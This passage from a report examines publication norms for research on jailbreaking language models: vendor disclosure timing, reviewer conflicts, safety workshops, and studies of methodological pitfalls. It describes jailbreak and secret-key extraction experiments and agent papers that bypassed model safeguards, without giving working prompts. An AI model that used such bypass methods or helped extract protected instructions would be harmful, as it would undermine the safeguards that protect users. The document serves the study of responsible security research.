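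Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place could attract people looking for unfixed flaws, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports. Authors can limit the risk by first sending a short description and asking for a named contact, then sending the working prompts only to that person.

When a model is downloadable, authors should also consider notifying the companies that run it for customers. Those companies can add filters, even though nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

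### How long to wait

With ordinary software, the delay before publication gives the developer time to write a patch and users time to install it. A chatbot company can update its servers for everyone at once, so it needs only the time to develop and test a fix. This suggests that the 60 to 90 days Lent and colleagues recommend would be generous for a new filter, although retraining a model might take longer.

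When Anthropic finds a vulnerability in someone else's software, it aims to release details after 30 days for the two most serious categories and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch. Researchers who report a flaw to Anthropic have to wait for written confirmation before publishing, with no fixed limit on the wait. It would be reasonable for them to ask Anthropic for similar deadlines.

The analogy with software flaws is weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks. One reason to publish serious software flaws quickly is that users can then protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected program, but people can't protect themselves from a stranger who uses a chatbot to plan an attack on them. Publishing the jailbreak method would still help other researchers build defences, but the public would benefit less than from news of a software flaw and might face a greater risk.

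Authors could release the paper and the prompts on separate dates. The paper could appear 45 days after the companies are notified, with the main finding, the models affected and the companies' responses. The authors would release working prompts only after a fix had proved reliable, and might never release the most dangerous ones. A few attacks could be reproduced from a description of the method alone, so the authors would have to withhold that too. At ICLR, the 45 days should end before submissions go online.

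The planned publication date should stand unless the company asks for more time and gives a reason, because a company that never answers shouldn't be able to delay a paper forever. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI shows the limit of this approach, since publishing a method for obtaining chemical weapons instructions would endanger people who weren't responsible for xAI's silence. Ten months after the report, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote publicly about that silence without revealing the jailbreak, which put some pressure on xAI without helping attackers.

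### When the reviewer works for the vendor

A reviewer who works for the company whose product a submission attacks has to choose between keeping the submission confidential and helping the company protect its customers. Kohno and colleagues (2023) use this and similar dilemmas to compare consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, with deontological ethics, which is based on duties and rights. They don't try to establish which is correct.

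A consequentialist might favour the reviewer telling the company if the flaw is dangerous and the authors don't plan to report it. But if reviewers from AI companies leaked submissions, authors would stop trusting the conferences and might hide important details or post their attacks online first. A deontologist would give the promise of confidentiality heavy weight, even if a leak would do some good, though the reviewer may also have a duty to protect people from serious harm.

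Jailbreak papers make the dilemma more likely because they often describe attacks on several companies' models, and those companies employ many of the people qualified to review the papers. A reviewer who also works on safety filters may find it hard to set aside a jailbreak they have just read about. If the company blocks the attack that week, the authors may suspect a leak, even if one of the reviewer's colleagues found the problem independently.

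A reviewer's best course is usually to ask the chairs whether the authors have notified the company. The chairs can ask the authors without revealing who raised the question, and the authors can then send the report themselves. The reviewer could go through the research ethics committee at IEEE S&P or use an ethics flag at ACL Rolling Review. This doesn't break confidentiality, and the company learns about the jailbreak a few days later than it would have from a leak. If the authors refuse and the danger is serious, the chairs should decide whether to break confidentiality, since they either don't work for the company or can hand the case to someone who doesn't.

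ICLR largely avoids the problem because submissions are public during review. An employee who is reviewing a paper can point colleagues to it, as any reader could, as long as they don't reveal their role as a reviewer.

Notifying the company before submission avoids the dilemma but creates a smaller problem with anonymity, because a reviewer from the company may recognise the attack and know who reported it. The reviewer may also have a reason to be harsh on a paper that embarrasses their employer. Chairs could ask authors to list the companies they attacked and notified in a field hidden from reviewers, then assign the paper to people who work elsewhere. If chairs need expert advice from one of those companies, they can ask an employee specific technical questions without giving that person a vote on the paper.

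## Workshops and conferences devoted to AI safety and security

Since 2023, authors have had many more places to submit jailbreak papers that aren't ready for a main conference. Most are workshops, which run for a day at a larger conference but have their own organisers, reviewers and rules. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is a standalone conference.

### Old outlets and new ones

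The oldest of these workshops, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), has met alongside CCS since 2008, and its organisers still invite papers on spam and intrusion detection. The 18th workshop, in 2025, had 24 papers, two of them with "jailbreak" in the title. One was about how researchers evaluate jailbreaks and the other about detecting them as attacks change over time, and neither presented a new attack. The 19th workshop, in 2026, had 39 papers, and one of its two top awards went to a study of data leaks in filters and automated jailbreak tools. The organisers had also added a group of AI safety topics to the call for papers, including tests of dangerous capabilities.

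SaTML also predates the first wave of jailbreak papers. Papernot (2022), in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, invited submissions six months before the release of ChatGPT. The conference was slow to take up language models. Robust Intelligence, a sponsor of the second meeting, reported in *Takeaways from SatML 2024* (2024) that fewer than five of 34 papers dealt directly with the dangers of these models. The company blamed a lack of resources at many research groups. It also did such research itself, so it had some interest in presenting it as scarce.

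The first of the newer workshops was Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), which NeurIPS (2023) describes as an interdisciplinary gathering. Four more followed in 2024. ICLR hosted one on secure and trustworthy language models (SeT LLM) in May, ICML (2024) hosted one on the "next generation" of AI safety in July, and NeurIPS held Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI on the same day in December.

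The ACL conferences gained a dedicated workshop for security research in 2025 with LLMSEC (2025). Rolling Review has no dedicated topic area for that research. *CFP STAI@ECML-PLDD* (Andresini, 2026) announced a first workshop on secure and trustworthy AI at ECML-PKDD, a European machine learning conference.

| Outlet | Host | First held | Papers, where published | Archival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
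| AISec | CCS | 2008 | 24 in 2025, 39 in 2026 | Yes |
| SaTML | None | 2023 | 34 in 2024 | Yes |
| SoLaR | NeurIPS, then COLM in 2025 | 2023 | No total | No |
| SeT LLM | ICLR in 2024, KDD in 2026 | 2024 | No total | No |
| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML | 2024 | No total | Not stated |
| Red Teaming GenAI | NeurIPS | 2024 | No total | Not stated |
| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS | 2024 | More than 100 | No |
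| LLMSEC | ACL | 2025 | 16 | Yes |
| STAI | ECML-PKDD | 2026 | No total | Not stated |

COLM is a conference on language modelling, and KDD is one on data mining. The figure for the *Workshop on NLP & LLM Security (LLMSEC)* comes from its ACL Anthology page.

Very few organisers publish the number of submissions. Li's *Co-Chair (TPC Chair)'s Report* (2026) gives it for a small new workshop called AI Safety and Security (AI-SS), which received 18 papers. Reviewers accepted seven and rejected nine, and the other two were withdrawn before review.

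### Growth compared with the rest of machine learning

The number of workshops of all kinds grew over these years. NeurIPS received 204 workshop proposals for its 2024 conference and accepted 56 (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*). For the meeting that opens this month, it received 477 and accepted 102, which will take place across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). ICML proposals rose from about 150 to 247 in a single year (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). ICLR doubled its workshop capacity in 2025.

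Workshops on safety and security don't seem to have grown faster than the rest. NeurIPS had five workshops in 2024 whose titles contain some form of "safe", "secure", "trustworthy", "adversary" or "red teaming", and it has six in 2026. Their share fell from 9% to 6% because the whole programme almost doubled. The count is rough, since it misses SoLaR, includes a workshop on quantum machine learning, and ignores the size of each workshop. Still, it is evidence against a boom in this subject in particular.

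Organisers also rename workshops and move them between conferences, so a list of new workshops exaggerates the growth. None of the three 2024 NeurIPS workshops in the table is on the 2026 list. Part of the subject has moved to AI agents, models that act through other software. The second Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond workshop took place at ICML in July, and the third will take place at NeurIPS in Sydney this month. The Paris programme includes a workshop on the foundations of language model security, the closest match to jailbreak research.

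AISec is a better measure because it has kept its name and its host. The number of papers there rose by 63% between 2025 and 2026. But the organisers had added a category for benchmark papers, and 15 of the 39 papers were about using AI for security, not about attacks on AI. ICML's workshop proposals rose by 65% over the same year, so AISec's growth looks fairly ordinary.

### What the organisers ask of authors

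| Call | Unfinished or unusual work | Ethics statement | Time from deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLaR 2024 | Works in progress | Encouraged | 25 days |
| Safe Generative AI 2024 | Ongoing work | Not mentioned | 7 days (planned) |
| LLMSEC 2025 | Qualitative work and "war stories" | Outside the page limit | 32 days |
| SeT LLM 2026 | Four-page papers | Not mentioned | 30 days |
| AISec 2026 | Position and open-problem papers | Encouraged | 47 days |
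| SaTML 2025 | Position papers | Not mentioned | 76 days |

For comparison, authors in the first CCS cycle of 2026 waited 85 days for a decision.

The workshops accept research that a main conference would probably reject for its form alone. LLMSEC's war stories, for example, are accounts of real security investigations that don't need new quantitative results. A company employee could write one about how a jailbreak report led to a fix. This would fill a gap in the literature, since authors often never learn what happened to their reports.

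None of these calls specifically invites negative results, but SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* shows that the 2024 organisers gave one of their few contributed talks to *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Such a result helps developers because it suggests that an attack on one model is less of a threat to others, and it saves other teams from repeating the search.

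The workshops ask for less on ethics than their host conferences do. NeurIPS has a compulsory checklist and ethics reviewers. SoLaR's 2024 organisers only encouraged a "Social Impacts Statement", and the Safe Generative AI organisers listed ethical implications as a topic but did not ask authors to discuss those of their own paper. In its guidance for workshop proposals, NeurIPS (2025) told organisers to explain how they would manage conflicts of interest when judging submissions.

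AISec authors follow the CCS formatting instructions, but the workshop doesn't repeat the CCS requirement for an ethics appendix. It is stricter than CCS about the use of language models. Every paper must include a paragraph saying whether the authors used generative AI, even if they didn't, and reviewers must declare their own use.

No call in the table requires authors to notify a vendor. IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) mentions disclosure only to confirm that authors may tell vendors about a vulnerability during review, as the first call did. The omission is most surprising at LLMSEC, because one of its organisers, Derczynski, and one of its keynote speakers, Galinkin, co-wrote the study by Lent and colleagues that found no disclosure statement in 80 papers. The organisers invited "proofs-of-concept of LLM exploits" without asking authors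 to warn anyone first.

This gap affects the main conferences too, because a workshop often publishes the attack first. SeT-LLM (2026) lists jailbreaks among its topics, set a July 15 deadline for final versions, and posts accepted papers on its website. If a team planned to submit a longer version to a security conference and notify the vendor by that conference's disclosure deadline, it would have followed both sets of rules, but the vendor could still have learned about the jailbreak from the workshop's website. A sentence in each workshop's call asking authors to notify the vendor before the final version goes online would prevent this.

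### From workshop to conference

Several well-known jailbreak papers appeared at workshops before conferences. The main result of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's paper on simple adaptive attacks barely changed between the ICML workshop and ICLR.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also wrote *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, which the programme of NeurIPS's *Safe Generative AI* workshop lists as a talk in December 2024. ICLR accepted it for 2025. The first preprint, from July 2024, predates OpenAI's o1 models, but the ICLR version includes tests on them, which answers the common objection that the target models are old. The workshop probably had little to do with this addition, because papers for ICLR 2025 were already under review when the workshop's organisers made their decisions in October.

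The negative result on image jailbreaks also went from a NeurIPS workshop to ICLR 2025. Its acceptance shows that a main conference will take a careful report of failure, at least when the question is interesting enough. Lapid and colleagues published their ICLR workshop paper in a journal, *Applied Sciences*, instead. The paper by Chao and colleagues on an automated attack took the longest, appearing at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and at SaTML in 2025.

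These examples are all successes, so they can't show how much workshops help. Papers that appeared only at a workshop are harder to trace, and some of their authors may never have wanted to publish them elsewhere.

If another conference has rejected a paper, SaTML requires its authors to attach the latest reviews, unedited except to keep them anonymous, and describe how they responded. This makes changes between versions easier for reviewers to see. A jailbreak team whose earlier reviewers criticized a weak judge, for example, can't hide that criticism from the new ones. But a reviewer who reads three old complaints about novelty may start out expecting to agree with them.

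### Faster feedback or easier credit?

On one view, the workshops help the field by keeping routine papers out of crowded main programmes and sending them to people who know the subject. AISec had more than 130 reviewers in 2026, many of them specialists in attacks on machine learning. That is an advantage over ICLR's more general pool, although some AISec reviewers work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind or Meta.

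The less flattering view is that a workshop paper is an easy way to add a famous conference's name to a CV. The rules leave plenty of room for submitting the same work more than once. SoLaR accepts papers that are under review elsewhere, and Safe Generative AI excluded only work that had been published or accepted for publication, so a team could have presented the same jailbreak at both on consecutive days in December 2024. Red Teaming GenAI accepted papers of up to nine pages, the same length as a full NeurIPS paper that year, so a full paper could be submitted without being shortened.

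AISec and LLMSEC are archival workshops, so their papers appear in permanent proceedings and authors generally can't submit the same work to a conference afterwards. Authors get credit for a publication, but any feedback comes too late to improve a conference version of the same paper. SECAI, a security and AI workshop at the European security conference ESORICS, accepts works in progress but publishes them in Springer proceedings, which could leave a half-finished jailbreak study as the permanent version.

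Non-archival workshops are better suited to feedback if their decisions arrive well before the next conference deadline. SeT LLM's *About The Workshop* (2024) gave a decision date of March 3, more than two months before that year's NeurIPS deadline, so authors had time to add a stricter judge or another defence. Safe Generative AI planned to decide on all its papers within a week. Reviewers can spot a missing threat model in that time, but they are unlikely to check whether 400 graded responses are really harmful.

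Workshop programmes offer only limited support for the idea that workshops mainly take routine attack papers. At least eight Safe Generative AI papers had a form of "jailbreak" in the title. Judging by their titles, about three of these presented attacks and the rest covered defences or measurement. Some attack papers, such as *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, don't use the word in their titles, so the true balance may be more even.

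Acceptance rates don't show whether workshops have a lower standard. AI-SS accepted 39% of its submissions, against 27.4% at ICLR in 2026, but it had only 18 submissions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 61%. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because authors may send their weaker papers to workshops. A workshop could then accept a smaller share of its submissions than ICLR and still have a lower standard.

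A better test would match the 2024 workshop programmes with ICLR's open archive and record which papers improved and which ones ICLR later accepted. It would also need a comparison group of similar jailbreak papers that did not appear at the workshops. Otherwise, a high acceptance rate might only mean that the most ambitious teams submit to many venues.

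## Whether venue policy improved the papers

The security conferences' rules have changed what authors write about ethics and how many of them submit their code for checking. No study appears to have shown that the rules led more jailbreak authors to warn companies or made anyone's experiments sounder. The best evidence on those two points comes from papers that mostly predate the strictest rules, so it is mainly useful as a baseline for later comparison.

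### What a rule can change

A conference rule can affect the statements authors write, how they disclose and release an attack, and how sound their experiments are. Improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. For example, a team can write a good ethics statement without disclosing the attack to anyone, or disclose it to several companies and still use a judge that counts empty answers as successes.

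Published papers can also improve without any change in what authors do. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers a year on attacks against live chatbots, and 40 come from teams that told the company that runs the chatbot. The conference accepts 20 papers without considering disclosure, so about eight come from teams that disclosed. The next year, it rejects every paper whose team hasn't told the company and accepts 20 of the other 40. The disclosure rate among published papers rises from about 40% to 100%, but teams reported no more attacks than before, and the 60 papers rejected for nondisclosure may appear elsewhere.

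Researchers would need to see rejected papers to tell whether a venue's policy led to better submissions or stricter selection, and USENIX Security, CCS and IEEE S&P do not release them. ICLR does, but it has no disclosure rule whose effect researchers could test.

Policy rejections fell sharply between USENIX Security's two 2025 cycles, as authors learned to include an ethics section. This is the clearest sign of a change in submissions, but the change was only in the ethics statements.

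### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful study of whether the experiments were sound. It reviews 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 at the four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences. The papers studied the security of language models or used the models for security tasks.

Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls. Two of them read each paper independently and then discussed their differences. A larger group settled the 25 ratings, out of 648, on which the pairs couldn't agree. The average agreement score was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so another team might well rate some papers differently.

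| Pitfall | Papers affected, at least partly or probably | Of these, papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model not identified | 62 | 0 |
| Test data possibly seen in training | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions extended to untested models | 34 | 5 |
| Input too long for the model | 24 | 10 |
| One fixed or vague prompt | 23 | 5 |
| Model relies on irrelevant features | 22 | 2 |
| Training on unchecked web data | 20 | 0 |
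| Unchecked labels from a language model | 15 | 9 |
| Training on model-generated data | At least 10 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the cases. The first result sounds worse than it is, because 62 of the papers failed to identify the exact model, which authors can fix with one line. When a company keeps its training data secret, authors may be unable to rule out an overlap with the test data, and can only disclose that possibility.

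The pitfalls also affect jailbreak research in different ways. Unchecked labels are a serious problem because a lenient judge can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Overlap with training data could even make an attack look weaker than it is, if the developer trained the model to refuse the requests in the benchmark.

Of the 72 papers, 38 were about the security or safety of language models. On average, these papers clearly had about 20% of the nine pitfalls, compared with 28% for papers about repairing software vulnerabilities. Evertz and colleagues don't give separate figures for jailbreak papers. They didn't reveal which paper had which pitfall, to avoid harming the authors' reputations, so anyone else who wanted those figures would have to rate the papers again.

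The study can serve as a baseline for the later rules, but it can't test them. USENIX Security began requiring every paper to discuss ethics and share artifacts in 2025, after the newest papers in the sample appeared. The results also combine eight conferences and leave out rejected submissions. A team could apply the same published guidelines to papers from 2025 and 2026, but some pitfalls may not be rarer in them, because the new rules mostly covered ethics and artifacts and gave authors little reason to try a second prompt.

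### One model name, several success rates

To show why the exact model matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and told them to keep it confidential. They then tried about 1,000 times to extract it from each version, using 16 types of attack that included jailbreaks. An attack succeeded if the key appeared in the reply, so no judge was needed. But leaking a key is not the same as giving harmful instructions, so the rates are only a rough guide to ordinary jailbreak results.

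Two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts. Two versions of GPT-4 differed less, with rates of 9.6% and 8.1%. Three versions of GPT-4o had rates between 0.1% and 1.0%, so low that a few successes determine their order.

The team also tested downloadable models at different levels of quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They used copies from Ollama and TheBloke.

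| Model and source | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

At 4 bits, the two copies of CodeLlama differed by 43 percentage points. The most heavily quantized models were often the easiest to attack, but Ollama's copy of Llama 2 leaked the key least often at 2 bits, perhaps because it had become too poor a model to follow the attack.

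These differences are much larger than the gains of about five points that Rando complained about in routine jailbreak papers. If a team tests its attack on one version of a model and takes an older attack's score from a paper that used another version, the change of version could account for the whole improvement. Reporting the model's exact version, source and quantization would take authors little effort, and a rule requiring it would let reviewers catch this problem.

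### Why average success rates are a poor measure of progress

Comparing the success rates that papers reported before and after a rule wouldn't show the rule's effect. Hong, Wu and colleagues show why in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, first released in October 2025 and since revised. They collected 272 studies, the latest from May 2026, and tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models under matched conditions, with 100 harmful requests and three automated judges.

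A low attack success rate didn't always mean that a model was safe. On models the team ran itself, about 20% of requests got a harmful answer when asked directly but not after an attack had rewritten them, compared with about 4% on models available only through a company's interface. Sometimes the weaker models didn't understand the rewritten request. If jailbreak papers move from small models to more capable ones, their reported success rates could rise even if the attacks and the quality of the research stay the same.

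Other choices also changed the results. Many attacks use a second model to write prompts, and their success depended partly on which one the team chose. These attacks seemed to do better than others on the models the team ran itself, but they did worse when the team left out a single attack, GPTFUZZER. One judge graded identical responses differently when given a different description of the harmful behaviour. One defence appeared helpful according to some judges and harmful according to others.

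Hong and colleagues compared their work with 12 earlier evaluations and found that none required all attacks to use the same assistant model. They designed the comparison around features of their own study, so it favours them, but others can easily check whether a control is missing. Their experiments don't show whether papers became more consistent after a rule change. A study of that would have to either check whether authors reported the model, settings and judge, or rerun the attacks under the same conditions.

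### Peer-reviewed papers and preprints

If peer review improved how papers handled ethics, peer-reviewed papers might be expected to do better than preprints. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) made this comparison for a related subject, language model agents that carry out cyberattacks. The current version, revised in 2026, covers 54 papers. Happe and Cito found 35 peer-reviewed papers through a database search and 19 preprints by following citations to two early papers, one of which was their own.

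| | Peer-reviewed papers (35) | Preprints (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of ethics and misuse | Less common | About 1.5 times as common |
| Released code or attack prompts | 40% | 68% |
| Withheld or restricted code for stated security reasons | 0 papers | 4 papers |
| Bypassed a model's safeguards or chose a model with weaker ones | 23% | 21% |

Happe and Cito report no statistically significant differences between the groups. The 4–0 split on restricting code would be fairly unlikely by chance if it were the only comparison, but they scored the papers on eleven dimensions.

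The comparison does not support the idea that peer review improved ethics reporting. It doesn't show that review failed either, because the two groups contain different papers. Many of the peer-reviewed papers appeared at small conferences, where reviewers may have had no detailed ethics rule to apply. A better comparison would check what the published version of each paper added to its preprint.

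Across both groups, 57% of the papers recognised that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access to the code or giving defenders specific advice about language model attackers. Authors who recognised the danger more often gave defenders at least some general advice (52%, against 9% of the others). They also reported concrete measures more often (23% against 4%), but that difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. A rule that makes authors discuss misuse might therefore produce mostly general advice.

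Nine papers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the company that made the model. With so few papers, the true disclosure rate could be as high as 28% (95% confidence). Three other teams contacted a company about dangerous abilities they had observed.

This result applies only partly to jailbreak papers. In the agent papers, the bypass served to get the experiment running, and authors may not have considered it a discovery. In a jailbreak paper, the bypass is the main finding, so a reviewer is more likely to ask about disclosure. Still, the agent papers suggest that some security researchers regard bypassing a model's safeguards as routine. Similarly, Lent and colleagues found no disclosure statements in 80 language-processing papers.

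The gap between discussion and action probably carries over better. Happe and Cito predict that the 2026 rules may not close it, because authors can satisfy most requirements by describing stakeholders and harms. That is plausible for the ethics appendix, but less convincing for USENIX Security's 2026 disclosure rule and the IEEE S&P deadline, since both venues asked authors to contact someone.

### The evidence on artifacts

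*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) reports that Olszewski and colleagues examined nearly 750 machine learning papers from a decade of the four leading security conferences. Only 40% had artifacts, and introducing committees to check them brought no statistically significant improvement in whether they were available or worked. Authors could generally ignore those committees without penalty.

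USENIX Security made artifact sharing compulsory in 2025, and the number of artifacts in its evaluation process rose from 142 to 394, according to *Security Conferences*. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* describes such requirements as the strongest way to increase participation.

In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to find links to artifacts in nearly 9,000 papers that the four conferences had published since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over the period, but recent policy changes didn't consistently coincide with further increases. The changes did coincide with a move to more stable hosting services.

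The two results are compatible because they count different things. The study by Vansteenhuyse and colleagues would count an author who put code on a personal website in 2024 as sharing it, even if the author didn't submit it for evaluation. In 2025 the same author would have had to submit the code, which would add one to the USENIX figures without making any more code public. The rule would still have helped if the author had moved the files somewhere more permanent.

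Under USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, checks of whether the code ran and reproduced the results remained optional in 2025. Yet the number of artifacts that passed the check for working code rose from 126 to 204, and the number with reproduced results from 99 to 150. Authors who had already prepared their files for the compulsory check may have found it easy to continue to the optional ones. The share of evaluated artifacts with reproduced results fell from 70% to 38%, but only because many more authors had to enter the process.

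This is the best evidence that a conference rule changed what authors did, not just what they wrote in their statements. But it covers all of computer security, and jailbreak authors can use the exception for dangerous artifacts. Working code also doesn't make an experiment sound, since a shared program can reproduce the errors of a weak judge.

### Comparing the change at two conferences

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. A study of the 2025 and 2026 rules could use their figures as a good baseline. The table gives their results for two of the conferences.

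| Papers from 2024 | USENIX Security (416) | CCS (329) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | 124 (30%) | 56 (17%) |
| Mention of vulnerability disclosure | 118 (28%) | 52 (16%) |
| Discussion of benefits and harms | 79 (19%) | 32 (10%) |
| Research with human participants | 68 (16%) | 15 (5%) |

USENIX Security was already ahead of CCS before it required an ethics section, so comparing the two conferences only in 2026 would attribute an existing difference to the new rules. Comparing USENIX Security in 2024 and 2026 would mix the effect of the rules with the effects of everything else that changed in those years. The usual solution, difference in differences, is to measure the change at each conference and subtract the change at CCS from the change at USENIX Security.

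The next table shows how this would work for jailbreak papers that attacked a live product. All its numbers are invented.

| Invented example: authors told the vendor before submission | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | +30 points |
| CCS | 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | +20 points |

Disclosure rose by 30 points at USENIX Security and 20 points at CCS, so the estimated effect of the USENIX rules is 10 points. This assumes that disclosure at USENIX Security would also have risen by 20 points without the rules. Researchers could check whether that is reasonable by comparing how disclosure changed at the two conferences in earlier years.

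The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about −29 to +49 points for these invented counts. Narrowing the margin to ten points either way would take about 350 such papers from each conference in each year, but CCS published only 329 papers on all subjects in 2024. Researchers would therefore have to combine several years or include papers on ordinary software vulnerabilities, and even then only a large effect would be easy to detect.

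CCS is a poor comparison for 2026 because it sent its authors to USENIX's ethics policy for guidance that year. If CCS authors followed that policy, subtracting the change at CCS would hide part of the policy's effect. 2025 is a better year for studying the compulsory ethics section, since only USENIX Security required one then. The strict disclosure rule arrived in 2026, when IEEE S&P also tightened its own disclosure rule.

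Researchers could use the same method to measure all three kinds of change, with a suitable outcome for each. For statements, they could record whether authors named the people at risk and explained why they published. For disclosure, they would need the dates when authors contacted the company and submitted the paper. For soundness, two people could rate papers against the guidelines from *Chasing Shadows*, with the conference and year removed so that their expectations didn't influence the ratings.

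### What could mislead such a study

Changes in subject matter could easily look like an effect of policy. In 2024, 90 of the 116 papers with human participants had a separate ethics section, compared with 180 of the other 1,038. If USENIX Security and CCS had both matched those rates, their different mixes of papers alone would have produced a gap of about seven percentage points in the share of papers with such a section, more than half of the actual 13. Restricting the study to jailbreak papers would remove most, but not all, of this problem. USENIX Security introduced a stricter scope test for machine learning in 2026, so its jailbreak papers from that year may more often be about complete products, which have an obvious vendor to notify.

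Better models would remove some pitfalls regardless of conference policy. Of the 15 vulnerability-detection papers that Evertz and colleagues reviewed, eight used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens at a time. Newer models accept far longer inputs, so the pitfall of truncating inputs should become rarer. That would lower the total number of pitfalls, and readers might wrongly credit peer review for the drop.

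Disclosure has also become easier for reasons unrelated to conference rules. A team that couldn't find an address for reporting a jailbreak in 2024 may have given up, while in 2026 it might have used FLARE-AI. If this change helped authors at both conferences equally, the subtraction would remove its effect.

The subtraction increases the error when authors choose a conference for its rules. Suppose five teams that don't want to contact a company submit to CCS instead of USENIX Security. The disclosure rate rises at USENIX Security and falls at CCS, so the method counts the same five teams twice, although none of them changed whether it disclosed. Researchers could check for this by asking authors where they had considered submitting. USENIX and CCS could also compare their submission lists in confidence, which would show whether rejected papers had moved from one to the other as well.

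AI-written and compulsory statements are both a problem for any study that counts words or headings. Hantke and colleagues ended their count of ethics terms in 2024 because USENIX began requiring authors to discuss ethics in 2025. Later researchers should look for facts that are hard to invent, such as whom the authors contacted, when, and what the company replied. They could then ask the companies to confirm a sample.

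### The next opportunity

USENIX Security's decision to drop its disclosure rule for 2027 offers a second chance to measure the rule's effect. IEEE S&P kept its deadline, so it is a better comparison than CCS. If the rule caused earlier disclosure, the share of USENIX authors who contact vendors before submitting should fall in 2027 relative to the share at IEEE S&P. If it doesn't fall, the rule may have had little effect, or authors may have kept a habit it taught them. Interviews with authors who published under both sets of rules could help separate these explanations.

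AI companies could also provide evidence by publishing the number of jailbreak reports they receive from academics each week. A jump just before the 2026 USENIX submission deadlines, with no similar jump before the 2027 ones, would be good evidence that the rule had prompted authors to report jailbreaks. These counts would also include reports from teams whose papers USENIX later rejected, which a study of published papers would miss.
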